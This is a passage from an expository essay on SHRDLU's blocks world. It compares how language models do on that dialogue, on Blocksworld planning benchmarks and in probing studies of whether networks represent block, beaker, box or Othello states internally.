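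Another line needs no memory of past events, but its grammar is awkward: "Does the shortest thing the tallest pyramid's support supports support anything green?" The first "support" is a noun and the other two are verbs. The tallest pyramid is the red one, and its support is a large green cube. That cube supports the red pyramid and the little red cube, and the red cube is the shorter of the two. The green pyramid is on the red cube, so the answer is yes.

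Answering this takes a few look-ups once the grammar is clear, provided the description of the table is complete. SHRDLU looks in its database, and a model in Hesse's test can look in the JSON. The typed conversation does not include the height of any pyramid, so even a perfect reader of English could not answer with certainty from the conversation alone.

Near the end, the user asks "why did you drop it?" about the largest block, and SHRDLU rejects the question because it has no record of a drop. A language model with Hesse's tools has probably picked up this block and let go of it. It could reply that it put the block down and did not drop it, or accept the user's wording and say that it needed its hand free. The first answer is more accurate, since putting a block down isn't dropping it, but two scorers might disagree about whether the second is wrong enough to lose the point.

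### Why the two results do not conflict

GPT-4's 16 per cent and GPT-5-pro's 93 per cent (38 out of 41) come from models of different generations on different tasks. GPT-4 had to work out the final state of the table from a dialogue. With twenty commands, that meant applying twenty changes in the right order, and an early mistake could make later answers wrong. The models in Hesse's test were given the exact positions, so to answer a question about where a block was, they only had to find the right entry.

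The two figures also summarise different things. The 16 per cent comes from the hardest conditions of a test about locations, while the 93 per cent covers a whole conversation, including lines that require no tracking, such as "can the table pick up blocks?"

GPT-5-nano got only 13 points with the same exact data and tools as GPT-5-pro, so exact data do not guarantee a good score, and the strength of the model matters a great deal. To find out how much the data contributed, someone would have to run GPT-5-pro without the JSON or GPT-4 with it, and neither comparison includes such a run.

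An informal trial from September 2025 suggests that the form of the record matters too. Lee (2025), in *ChatGPT (2025) is dumber than Shrdlu (1970)*, showed the free version of ChatGPT-5 a picture of a SHRDLU-like table and asked it to move things and draw the result. After the first command, the blue block was in the box as requested, but the little red block had disappeared and the small pyramids had become cones. ChatGPT then failed to draw the blue pyramid on the blue block, but when asked what was in the box, it said that there was a blue block with a blue pyramid on top.

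Lee's conclusion that ChatGPT does not understand what it is talking about goes further than the trial supports. As Lee points out, the answer about the box was correct according to the instructions and wrong only according to the picture. ChatGPT's text was consistent with at least this part of the conversation, but its pictures changed objects that nobody had asked it to change. SHRDLU and Hesse's test each use a single exact record of the scene, so the text and the scene could not have diverged like this unnoticed.

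### How much the 38 points prove

GPT-5-pro's score shows that a language model can do at least some of what SHRDLU's blocks world requires. It is weaker evidence of how reliable language models are, because Hesse ran each system only once and describes the scoring as "a bit ad-hoc".

Scoring is difficult partly because two systems can both follow the instructions and end up with different arrangements of blocks. The user asks for a stack made of both red blocks and "either a green cube or a pyramid". SHRDLU uses a green cube, and later says, correctly, that it touched four objects while building the stack: the three in the stack and the green pyramid it had to remove. A model could instead lift the green pyramid off the red cube, stack the two red blocks and put the pyramid back on top. It would then have touched only three objects, so its correct answer would be "three".

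A mistake on one line can also cause problems on later ones. The questions about when, why and how SHRDLU moved things all refer back to the stack, so they don't make sense if the model failed to build it. A single error can therefore lose a model many points, and a low score may understate how much of the conversation it could handle.

The dialogue has also been in print since the early 1970s and is on many websites, so it was very likely in the models' training data. A model might know that the answer to "what does the box contain?" is the blue pyramid and the blue block without checking the scene. There are some signs that GPT-5-pro was not just reciting the dialogue. It had to produce working tool calls, which the published dialogue doesn't contain. Hesse also noticed that the model tended to call objects by their names in the JSON, whereas SHRDLU describes them by size, colour and shape.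 But a model could put a remembered answer into new words, so these signs are not conclusive.

Finally, the test leaves out one of SHRDLU's better feats, which was applying rules that the user had just given it. SHRDLU did this in the exchanges about who owns which blocks. As *SHRDLU resurrection* points out, the conversation exists in different versions, and the one on Winograd's website does not include those exchanges. The website version still has the definition of a steeple, but only a few other lines test whether a system can use something new.

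No one seems to have published a run of the dialogue with a model from 2026. A newer model could score at most three points higher than GPT-5-pro, so repeating Hesse's test would show little about how much models have improved.

### A fairer test

A better test would use the blocks world without the famous conversation. *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (2023) argues for testing systems with constructed activities that have a goal, and counts SHRDLU's blocks world as one. Such a game can test whether a system understands language in a situation without also testing how many facts about the world it can recall.

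A computer can generate as many tables as the tester wants, with new objects, sizes and positions, and matching dialogues. Zhao's Python-composed dialogues are a step in this direction. Some of the tables should come in pairs that differ in one respect. For example, the tester could give the request "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" twice, once with the pyramid already on a block outside the box and once with a block inside the box. The pyramid should go into the box in the first case and onto the block in the second. If a system scores only when it handles both tables correctly, memorising the dialogue will not help.

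A simulator should carry out every move and keep its own record of them. The tester can then compare each answer with what happened in that run, so a model that put a pyramid on its stack is right to say it touched three objects. "Why" questions are harder to check because the record doesn't include reasons for the moves. The tester can still use it to rule out some answers, such as a claim to have cleared a cube that had nothing on it.

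Researchers should run the same dialogues under three conditions to separate skill with language from keeping track of the blocks. In the first, the model would get the exact state of the table before every reply, as in Hesse's test. In the second, it would get only the starting state and the results of its own tool calls. In the third and hardest, it would get the starting state and a written account of the moves, and would have to work out the current state from them. People with pencil and paper should try the hardest condition too, because if they can't answer a question, the text may not contain enough information.

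A test of a language model on SHRDLU's dialogue should present the user's messages one at a time. The Decoder's *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations, new study finds* describes an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which 15 models received tasks either complete or in pieces over several messages. Average accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to 51 per cent when the tasks came in pieces. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the figures are out of date, but the experiment shows that a test with the whole dialogue in one prompt could overestimate how well a model would do in conversation.

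Testers should also run each system on each dialogue several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Using more questions makes the score more precise. If a system answers a fraction p of all questions of this kind correctly, its score on n independent questions will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, the difference is about 4.7 percentage points with 41 questions and 0.9 points with 1,000. Questions in the same conversation are not independent, so a thousand questions from one long dialogue would be much less informative than a thousand spread over a hundred short ones.

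A fair comparison between SHRDLU and language models needs two sets of test sentences, scored separately. One would contain whatever strangers chose to type. SHRDLU would reject most of these sentences because of unfamiliar words or grammar, and the language models would win easily. The other would use only SHRDLU's vocabulary and the kinds of sentence its grammar covers. The restored program could compete on this set, and its exact record of every move would be an advantage in long dialogues.

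## How language models do at planning and tracking block moves

A conversation like SHRDLU's mixes grammar, memory and planning, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a low score. Blocksworld, a puzzle that planning researchers have used for decades, leaves out nearly all of the conversation. A system has to plan moves that reach a goal, and to do that it has to track where the blocks are after each move.

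### The puzzle

Blocksworld is simpler than SHRDLU's table. The blocks differ only in name, the table always has room for another one, and there are no pyramids and no box. The hand can do four things:

| Action | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| pick up X | the hand is empty, X is on the table, nothing is on X | the hand holds X |
| put down X | the hand holds X | X is on the table, the hand is empty |
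| unstack X from Y | the hand is empty, X is on Y, nothing is on X | the hand holds X, nothing is on Y |
| stack X on Y | the hand holds X, nothing is on Y | X is on Y, the hand is empty |

Researchers usually write such rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). They define each action by its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. A planning program then updates its record much as SHRDLU did, by deleting some facts and adding others.

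Suppose block C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. It is tempting to deal with one half of the goal at a time, but neither half works as a starting point. If the hand clears A and stacks it on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B. If it starts by putting B on C, then A is underneath both of them. The shortest plan clears A first and then builds the tower from the bottom:

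| Action | Where the blocks are afterwards |
|---|---|
| unstack C from A | C in the hand, A and B on the table |
| put down C | all three on the table |
| pick up B | B in the hand, A and C on the table |
| stack B on C | B on C, A on the table |
| pick up A | A in the hand, B on C |
| stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

This problem is called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, a researcher at MIT in SHRDLU's time. His program worked on one goal at a time and could not find the six-step plan.

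A computer can check any plan by applying the rules to each action in turn, whereas Hesse scored the SHRDLU dialogue by judging whether each answer was good enough.

### PlanBench and the disguised names

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned the puzzle into a test for language models. The prompt contains the rules in plain English, one problem with its solution, and a new problem to solve. A program converts the model's answer into formal actions and checks them. In other parts of the test, the model has to predict, for example, what will happen when someone carries out a given plan, or change a plan after something unexpected happens.

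In one of the published examples, a yellow block is on an orange one, a red block is on a blue one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 removes the yellow block, as it must, but then also takes the red block off the blue one unnecessarily. Its plan has six actions when four would be enough, but it counts as a success because it reaches the goal.

Blocksworld appears in so many textbooks and papers that a model might have learned what its solutions usually look like. PlanBench therefore includes versions that keep the rules but replace the names with misleading words or random strings. Picking up a block might become "attack", for instance. The change doesn't affect a planning program, but a model that relies on the ordinary meaning of "stack" can no longer use it. People would probably do worse with the strange names too, so a moderate drop in a model's score shows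 only that familiar words help. A collapse suggests that the model relied almost entirely on those words.

GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and hardly any of the disguised ones. In September 2024 the same research group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which solved nearly all of the ordinary problems and about half of the disguised ones.

### From five blocks to hundreds

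PlanBench's problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote new and much harder ones, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They used eight kinds of puzzle with 45 problems each, and did not let the models use tools. For comparison, they gave the same problems to Scorpion Maidu, which won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition, with half an hour for each. These are the numbers solved out of 360:

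| | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld problems, and Scorpion Maidu solved 29. Gemini solved 31 when the problems used random names.

The disguise often failed to hide Blocksworld from Gemini, whose written reasoning shows that it recognised the puzzle from the structure of the rules. But it never recognised four of the other puzzles, and it solved only seven fewer problems in total when those were disguised, which familiarity with Blocksworld can't explain.

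Corrêa and colleagues also found that Gemini often used a well-known shortcut: put every block on the table, then build the goal from scratch. This takes at most four actions per block and needs no search. A short program written only for Blocksworld could do the same for any number of blocks, whereas a general planner like Scorpion Maidu has to work out a method from the rules. The shortcut also makes tracking easier, because once every block is on the table, there is almost nothing to remember and the rest of the plan follows from the description of the goal. A valid plan with hundreds of actions is therefore good evidence that the model can stay accurate over a long plan, but weaker evidence that it could follow hundreds of moves chosen by someone else. In Zhao and Macbeth's dialogues, where GPT-4 did so badly, the model did not choose the order of the moves.

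Finding the shortest plan is harder than finding any plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on problems for which they could calculate the minimum. The model had to collect blocks from separate towers and stack them in a new one. Each block in the way costs two actions, and so does each goal block except the one at the bottom of the new tower:

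shortest plan = 2 × (blocks in the way) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

With 100 goal blocks and three blocks on top of each, the shortest plan takes 600 + 198 = 798 actions. Gemini found the shortest possible plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while the planner LAMA began to fail or produce needlessly long plans at about 25 goal blocks.

The paper's totals show that Gemini solved about 58 per cent of the problems in this series and only 21 per cent in the fewest possible actions, even though the paper describes the model's successful plans as strictly optimal. When each tower held two goal blocks, which made the order of the moves matter more, Gemini solved about as many problems but only 10 per cent optimally.

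Comparisons with planners also depend on how long the planner is allowed to run. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems in a test set, and the planner Fast Downward solved 13. The problems were chosen because they were hard for planners, which had five minutes for each. Corrêa and colleagues note that planners solve many problems in seconds on a single processor, and that language models use far more energy.

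### The study that found no tracking

Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) reach a very different conclusion in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners*. In the revised version, which uses plans generated between June and September 2026, they report "no clear evidence of logical derivation or state-tracking". Of the plans that failed, 58 per cent broke a rule with their first action.

The study tested eight models on 100 problems from each of five sets. Two of the sets are Blocksworld, one with three blocks and one with more. The others are about delivering packages (Logistics), moving passengers between floors (Elevator) and taking pictures from space (Satellite). Each problem had four prompts. Three were in English: one without a worked example, one with, and one that had the model keep track of the state as it planned. The fourth was in PDDL.

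The average success rate across all models and prompts was 0.30 on the larger Blocksworld set and 0.56 on the three-block set. It was 0.47 on Elevator, 0.22 on Satellite and 0.12 on Logistics.

These averages describe no model in particular. Half of the models are small open ones, which succeeded with 5 to 11 per cent of their plans overall. The results for the larger Blocksworld set, for six of the eight models, are much more varied:

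| | English, no example | English, one example | English, tracking the state | PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The two columns of zeros are suspicious. With the one-example English prompt, GPT 6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 have identical figures on every measure in the detailed results. For example, each model's plans would need an average of 12.85 changes to match a correct plan. Models from three companies are very unlikely to have made the same mistakes on a hundred problems. But they could easily have written the same correct plans, and a scoring fault would then have given them identical wrong scores. The scoring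 program might have confused the block names or compared the answers with the wrong problems. This is a guess, but the same three models had no such trouble when they tracked the state in English.

The results for Logistics are similar. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem with PDDL but none with the English prompts, where no plan got past the first action.

Armony and colleagues' data from 2025 make it doubtful that this was a failure of planning. The older and smaller o4-mini had a success rate of 0.91 over the three-block and Logistics sets together. If it had failed on Logistics with all three English prompts, its success rate could have been at most about 0.63 (five of the eight combinations of set and prompt, assuming similar numbers of plans in each). So o4-mini probably solved many of the problems on which every 2026 model scored at or near zero.

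*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) also supports this. In its tests, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 per cent without a planner on four PlanBench sets, two of them versions of Logistics. The most likely explanation for the Logistics zeros is that the scoring program misread the newer models' answers, even though Armony and colleagues had set it to accept some variations, such as "truck0" for "t0". But Claude Opus 4.8's score of 0.50 on Logistics with PDDL looks like a real weakness.

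On the Satellite problems, about 96 per cent of a typical GPT 6 Sol plan followed the rules when the prompts were in English, so the model evidently understood the actions. But only 10 to 34 per cent of the plans reached the goal, depending on the prompt, whereas all of them did with PDDL. Either the model missed something in the English descriptions or the descriptions left something out. If the model missed something, that would be a failure to understand language, which matters more for a comparison with SHRDLU than a failure to plan.

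Gemini 3.1 Pro's low score on three-block problems with the one-example English prompt seems to have another cause. It solved only 34 per cent of them, although it could solve larger ones. Nearly all the actions it wrote were correct and in the right place, but its plans were missing two or three actions on average, as if they had been cut off before the end.

Armony and colleagues also discarded 5,479 of the 16,000 plans they expected, because the model produced nothing, ran out of time or gave an answer the program couldn't read. A success rate of 1.00 therefore means every readable plan worked. Small models seem to account for many of the discards. Qwen3 14B has averages such as 0.50, 0.67 and 1.33 on Logistics with PDDL, which suggests that only about six of its hundred plans were left.

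The paper's general conclusion does not hold for the strongest models. GPT 6 Sol's readable Blocksworld plans were all valid with two of the prompts, which it could hardly have achieved without tracking the blocks in some way. The suspicious results come from two Blocksworld prompts and three Logistics prompts, a quarter of the combinations of set and prompt. Those plans mostly fail at the first action, so they probably account for a large part of the 58 per cent. The conclusion is much more plausible for the small models. Armony and colleagues are also right that language models are less reliable than planning programs, since no planner would solve a problem in one wording and fail completely in another.

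### Why long sequences are hard

If a model tracks each move correctly with probability p, and a mistake on one move doesn't affect the others, it tracks n moves in a row correctly with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per move | 10 moves | 50 moves | 200 moves | 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 82% | 36% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

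A model that gets each move right 98 per cent of the time seems good in a short conversation, but it will almost certainly make a mistake within 200 moves. Small improvements in accuracy make a large difference over many moves. Going from 98 to 99.9 per cent raises the chance of getting 50 moves in a row right from 36 to 95 per cent. This may partly explain why language models seemed to go from being unable to plan to planning well within about two years. To complete a 200-step plan half the time, a model needs to be about 99.65 per cent accurate per step, and the best models in Corrêa and colleagues' tests produced several valid plans longer than that. SHRDLU's accuracy per move was 100 per cent, as long as its program had no bugs.

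Real mistakes are not independent, however, because some make further mistakes more likely. *TIDE* (2026) had models play Blocksworld one move at a time and showed them the result of each move. Mistral-7B, a small model, spent 51 per cent of its moves repeating a loop that had already failed to make progress. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every problem and never got stuck in this way. Accuracy may also fall as a conversation gets longer, because the model has to find the relevant facts among more text. In that case, pⁿ overestimates accuracy on long sequences if p was measured on short ones.

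Other mistakes do no lasting harm. If a model wrongly records the red block as being on the table, and the user then says to put it on the green one, the model's record of the red block is correct again. The formula gives the probability that the whole history is free of mistakes, but a question about one block may depend only on the last few moves that involved it. A model can also detect an error and backtrack. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a way to train models to do this, using more than 9,000 Blocksworld problems with up to 12 blocks.

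Mistakes also cluster on particular problems. If a model gets half of the problems completely right and goes wrong early in the rest, its average accuracy per move poorly describes its performance on either half. Bohnet and colleagues saw something similar with Gemini 3 Pro, which began to fail on some problems beyond a certain size while still solving others just as large.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' scores fall when they must answer correctly every time instead of just once. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to get every variant in a group right on repeated tries.

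The fall would have been steeper if the mistakes had been independent. Even with just two tries at each of four questions, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would get all eight answers right only 78 per cent of the time. The models must therefore have tended to fail repeatedly on the same questions. Such failures are easier to tolerate than random ones if the user knows which questions cause them, but a user moving blocks usually doesn't.

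The figures probably make models look worse than they are in ordinary use, since each group started from a question that at least one model had already got wrong. Almost three quarters of the mistakes were in reading images, which text-only Blocksworld does not require. But the same caution applies to Hesse's single run of GPT-5-pro, because the model might have lost either the same three points or different ones on a second run.

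### Writing the state down

Statler, a system that Takuma Yoneda and colleagues presented in 2023, keeps a written description of the state of the table so that language models don't have to reconstruct it from the whole conversation. One model uses the description to choose what the robot should do, and another updates it after each action.

A model that keeps a written list of where the blocks are can update it one move at a time, rather than having to get all fifty moves right again every time someone asks a question. An error in the list still affects everything that depends on it, but a person or a program can see the error and correct it.

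Reasoning models now do some of this without a special system, by writing out intermediate states before they answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of about 65,000 tokens. Bohnet and colleagues found signs in Gemini's reasoning that it was simulating the moves one by one.

Asking a model to write out the state doesn't always help. In Armony and colleagues' results, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.34 to 1.00 on the three-block set, but GPT 6 Sol's score fell from 1.00 to 0.00 on Elevator, where its plans broke no rules but never reached the goal.

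Letting an ordinary program keep the record, as Hesse did, is more reliable. The model proposes a move, and the program carries it out or rejects it and returns the true result to the model. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) tested an agent of this kind on problems with 3 to 20 blocks, and checked each plan before accepting it. The agent did worst when part of the scene was hidden, solving 60 per cent of the problems and needing about three attempts at each. Even an exact record is of limited use if it is incomplete. SHRDLU did not have this problem because Winograd entered every object beforehand.

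The language model can also translate the user's request into PDDL and leave a planning program to find the moves. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports that this raised GPT-5-mini's average on the PlanBench sets from 77 to 92 per cent. GPT-5.4 also improved a lot, reaching 100 per cent on three of the four sets, while Gemini 3 Flash barely improved because its score was already near the maximum.

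The translation is then the weak point. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models goals that video game testers had written in informal English. All six translated more than 92 per cent correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96 per cent. Some of the failures came from ambiguous wording. A planner cannot catch these errors, because a misunderstood goal is still a valid planning problem.

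### Whose understanding it is

SHRDLU's parser relied on PLANNER and a database, and people usually judge the system as a whole. Anyone who credits that whole system with understanding the blocks should be ready to judge a language model together with its tools, rather than say that the model does not understand the blocks because it needs a database and a planner to move them correctly.

To judge a model, we need to know which parts of the task it does itself. A model that updates its own written record has to work out how each move changes the table. The record only saves it from having to remember the positions, as a board does for a chess player. When a program updates the record, a correct answer about where the red block is shows only that the model can read the entry. A model that passes a goal to a planner has shown that it can identify what the user wants, but not that it can work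 out how to achieve it.

The first of these is more important for understanding a request. If the user asks for the blue block on the red one and the model writes a goal that puts the red block on the blue one, the model's mistake will lead the planner to find a correct plan for the wrong tower.

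## Whether a language model holds a model of the situation inside it

The best language models can plan hundreds of block moves without breaking a rule, but their answers don't show how they do it. Unlike SHRDLU, they have no database that can be printed, so researchers have to find out whether any of the numbers a model computes while processing text represent the positions of the blocks.

### Reading the numbers inside a network

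Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a fixed number of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. Researchers call the numbers in these vectors activations. A mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token contributes, so the vector for the current word can include information about a box mentioned ten sentences ago.

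A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from the activations, such as whether the red cube is in the box. They run the network on thousands of short texts about blocks, save the activations from each, and label them with the right answer. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts that the cube is in the box if the total is high. If the probe is also right about new texts, the activations contain information about where the cube is.

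The network may not use the information that the probe detects. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations so that the probe's reading switches from "in the box" to "on the table", let the network continue, and check whether its answer changes to match. The same experiment on SHRDLU would be easy. If someone deleted the statement that the box contains the blue pyramid, the program would leave the pyramid out when asked what the box contains.

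Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, connect these methods to two conditions that philosophers place on representation: an internal state must carry information about a thing, and the system must use that information. They also describe a test for wrong answers. Suppose a model's answer puts the cube on the table when it is in the box. If the probe also gives "on the table", and correcting the activations corrects the answer, there is reason to think the model had recorded the wrong location.

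A probe can succeed even if the network hasn't learned to represent the situation. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about its input, and a powerful probe may compute the answer from that. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. A high score can also come from easy questions, as happened in a well-known early experiment.

### Beakers and boxes

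*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied BART and T5, language models that are small by today's standards. Some of the texts described seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. A linear probe on T5 identified the contents of 75.5 per cent of the beakers correctly, but got all seven right only 14.3 per cent of the time. With texts from a game about rooms, keys and chests, it got the whole situation right 53.8 per cent of the time.

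The researchers also altered T5's activations directly, using two texts that started with the same beakers. The first text ended by emptying the first beaker, and the second ended by emptying the second. They replaced the first text's activations for the description of the second beaker with those from the second text. The combined activations should have represented both beakers as empty, which neither text described. With this change, 75 per cent of the instructions T5 produced made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 38 and 29 per cent for the original texts.

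In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) examined the probe's successes. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7 per cent of the beakers still had their original contents when the probe read them. Many others were empty, which can be inferred from an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held before. The probe was right in 86.8 per cent of these easy cases but only 3.1 per cent of the rest, where the answer depended on both the original contents and the later changes. The intervention also used drained beakers, so it does not show whether the model tracks the contents in these harder cases.

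Kim and Schuster designed a harder task, partly inspired by Winograd's thesis. It has seven boxes, each holding up to three objects, and twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. GPT-3 mostly repeated each box's original contents. A GPT-3.5 model also trained on computer code did better, and still got the contents completely right for more than a quarter of the boxes that had changed seven times.

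This task measured the models' answers without examining their activations, and its formulaic sentences may have made small models seem less capable than they are. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) used short, readable stories instead and found that a network with only 410 million parameters did about as well as people.

### A network that learned Othello

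Board games are easier to study than stories because the exact position is known after every move. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello. In this game, players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the lines of discs they trap. Each token named a square, such as A4. The training data did not include the rules or any description of the board.

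After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

Probes that were small neural networks misclassified 1.7 per cent of the squares on the trained Othello network and about 26 per cent on an untrained copy. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent even on the trained network.

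The researchers then changed the network's activations to alter one disc and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. On 1,000 ordinary positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. The method worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, where the network could not have got the right moves from memorised games. It averaged 0.06 errors on those, instead of 2.59.

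Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probe had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Because the players alternate, the activations that mark a black disc on one turn mark a white disc on the next, so no fixed set of weights can pick out black. When the researchers trained a linear probe on "mine", "yours" and "empty", it read up to 99.6 per cent of the squares correctly. They could also change a disc by simple addition:

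new activations = old activations + α × direction for "mine"

Here α sets the size of the change, and the probe gives its direction. This change reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the more complicated method did.

This is the clearest case of a network that learned a model of a world from sequences of symbols, but the network relies on more than the board. In the second half of a game, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest there may be a simpler way to find moves by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Millière and Buckner cite later work that describes the network as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. They also know of no evidence that the network uses the board to try out future moves, whereas SHRDLU completed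 its plans before moving anything.

### How many moves fit into one pass

The Othello network has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so the network cannot be updating its board one move at a time. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If each update depends on the previous one and takes a layer, the network can make at most eight updates in a row. Larger models have more layers, but the number of layers does not increase with the number of moves the text describes.

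Many descriptions don't require a chain of updates. After "put the red block in the box", a network can find the red block from the last sentence that moved it, regardless of where the block was before. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which sorts tracking problems by difficulty, calls such changes writes "by value" and puts problems with only such writes in one of its easier classes. Swaps are harder. If the user says to swap the left and middle blocks, where the red block ends up depends on where the earlier moves left it.

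Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found evidence that transformers can learn to track swaps with far fewer layers than moves. The method they describe, called the associative algorithm, combines moves before applying them to any object. Suppose a red, a green and a blue block stand in a row in that order, and the user makes four moves:

1. Swap the left and middle blocks.
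2. Swap the middle and right blocks.
3. Swap the left and right blocks.
4. Take the left block to the right-hand end and close the gap.

Someone following the moves would get green, red, blue after the first; green, blue, red after the second; red, blue, green after the third; and blue, green, red after the fourth. Each step depends on the result of the previous one.

The associative algorithm instead works out what moves 1 and 2 do together and, in the same layer, what moves 3 and 4 do together. The next layer combines the two results:

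| | A block on the left goes to | A block in the middle goes to | A block on the right goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 1 and 2 | the right | the left | the middle |
| Moves 3 and 4 | the middle | the left | the right |
| All four moves | the right | the middle | the left |

For example, moves 1 and 2 take a block from the left to the right, and moves 3 and 4 return a block on the right to where it was, so the four moves together take a block from left to right. Applying the last row to red, green, blue gives blue, green, red, as before. The first two rows would be the same for three books, because they describe what the moves do, not where any particular object is.

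Each layer doubles the number of moves combined in a single result, so n moves need about log₂ n layers, or 2 for four moves, 7 for a hundred and 10 for a thousand. This works because grouping the moves doesn't change their combined effect. If a₁ to a₄ are the moves in order, then (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄) = a₁a₂a₃a₄.

Li, Guo and Andreas trained small language models, mostly one with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The share of arrangements that a probe could read rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as the algorithm predicts. Replacing activations with ones from other sequences gave a matching pattern. Some models also used a shortcut: they computed early on whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. The researchers found no sign that any model updated the arrangement one move at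 a time.

The models were accurate on sequences up to about as long as those in their training data, but accuracy dropped abruptly on longer ones. SHRDLU has no comparable cut-off, because it makes each update as the move happens. Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models specifically for this task and leave open whether language models use the same method on ordinary text.

Even log₂ n grows without limit, so the associative algorithm fails on long enough sequences in any network with a fixed number of layers. With three objects, a network can avoid this limit by counting certain kinds of move to find the final arrangement, which takes a fixed number of layers. With five or more objects, no fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of every length, provided a standard assumption in complexity theory holds.

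A model can track more moves by writing out its reasoning than it can in a single pass. Once it has written "after move 1: green, red, blue", it only needs to apply move 2 to get the next line, so the number of moves it can track depends on how much it can write. Millière and Buckner note that this lets models solve step-by-step problems that they can't solve in a single pass.

They also warn that a model's final answer may not depend on its written reasoning. In some experiments, models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning. To test whether an answer depends on a written list of block positions, a researcher can move the red block in one line of the list, let the model continue from there, and see whether the later lines and the answer change to match.

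### What larger language models do with boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined general-purpose language models using Kim and Schuster's boxes. The largest was Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024. Each model had to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the" without first writing out any reasoning.

Tang and colleagues trained one set of probes to read which box each object was in, and another to read whether each object was in the box that the question asked about. In CodeLlama 13B, the first set was right for fewer than 30 per cent of the objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 12 per cent. The second was right for nearly 90 per cent, where chance was about 50 per cent. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant information once the question makes clear which box matters, rather than keeping a running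 record of all the boxes.

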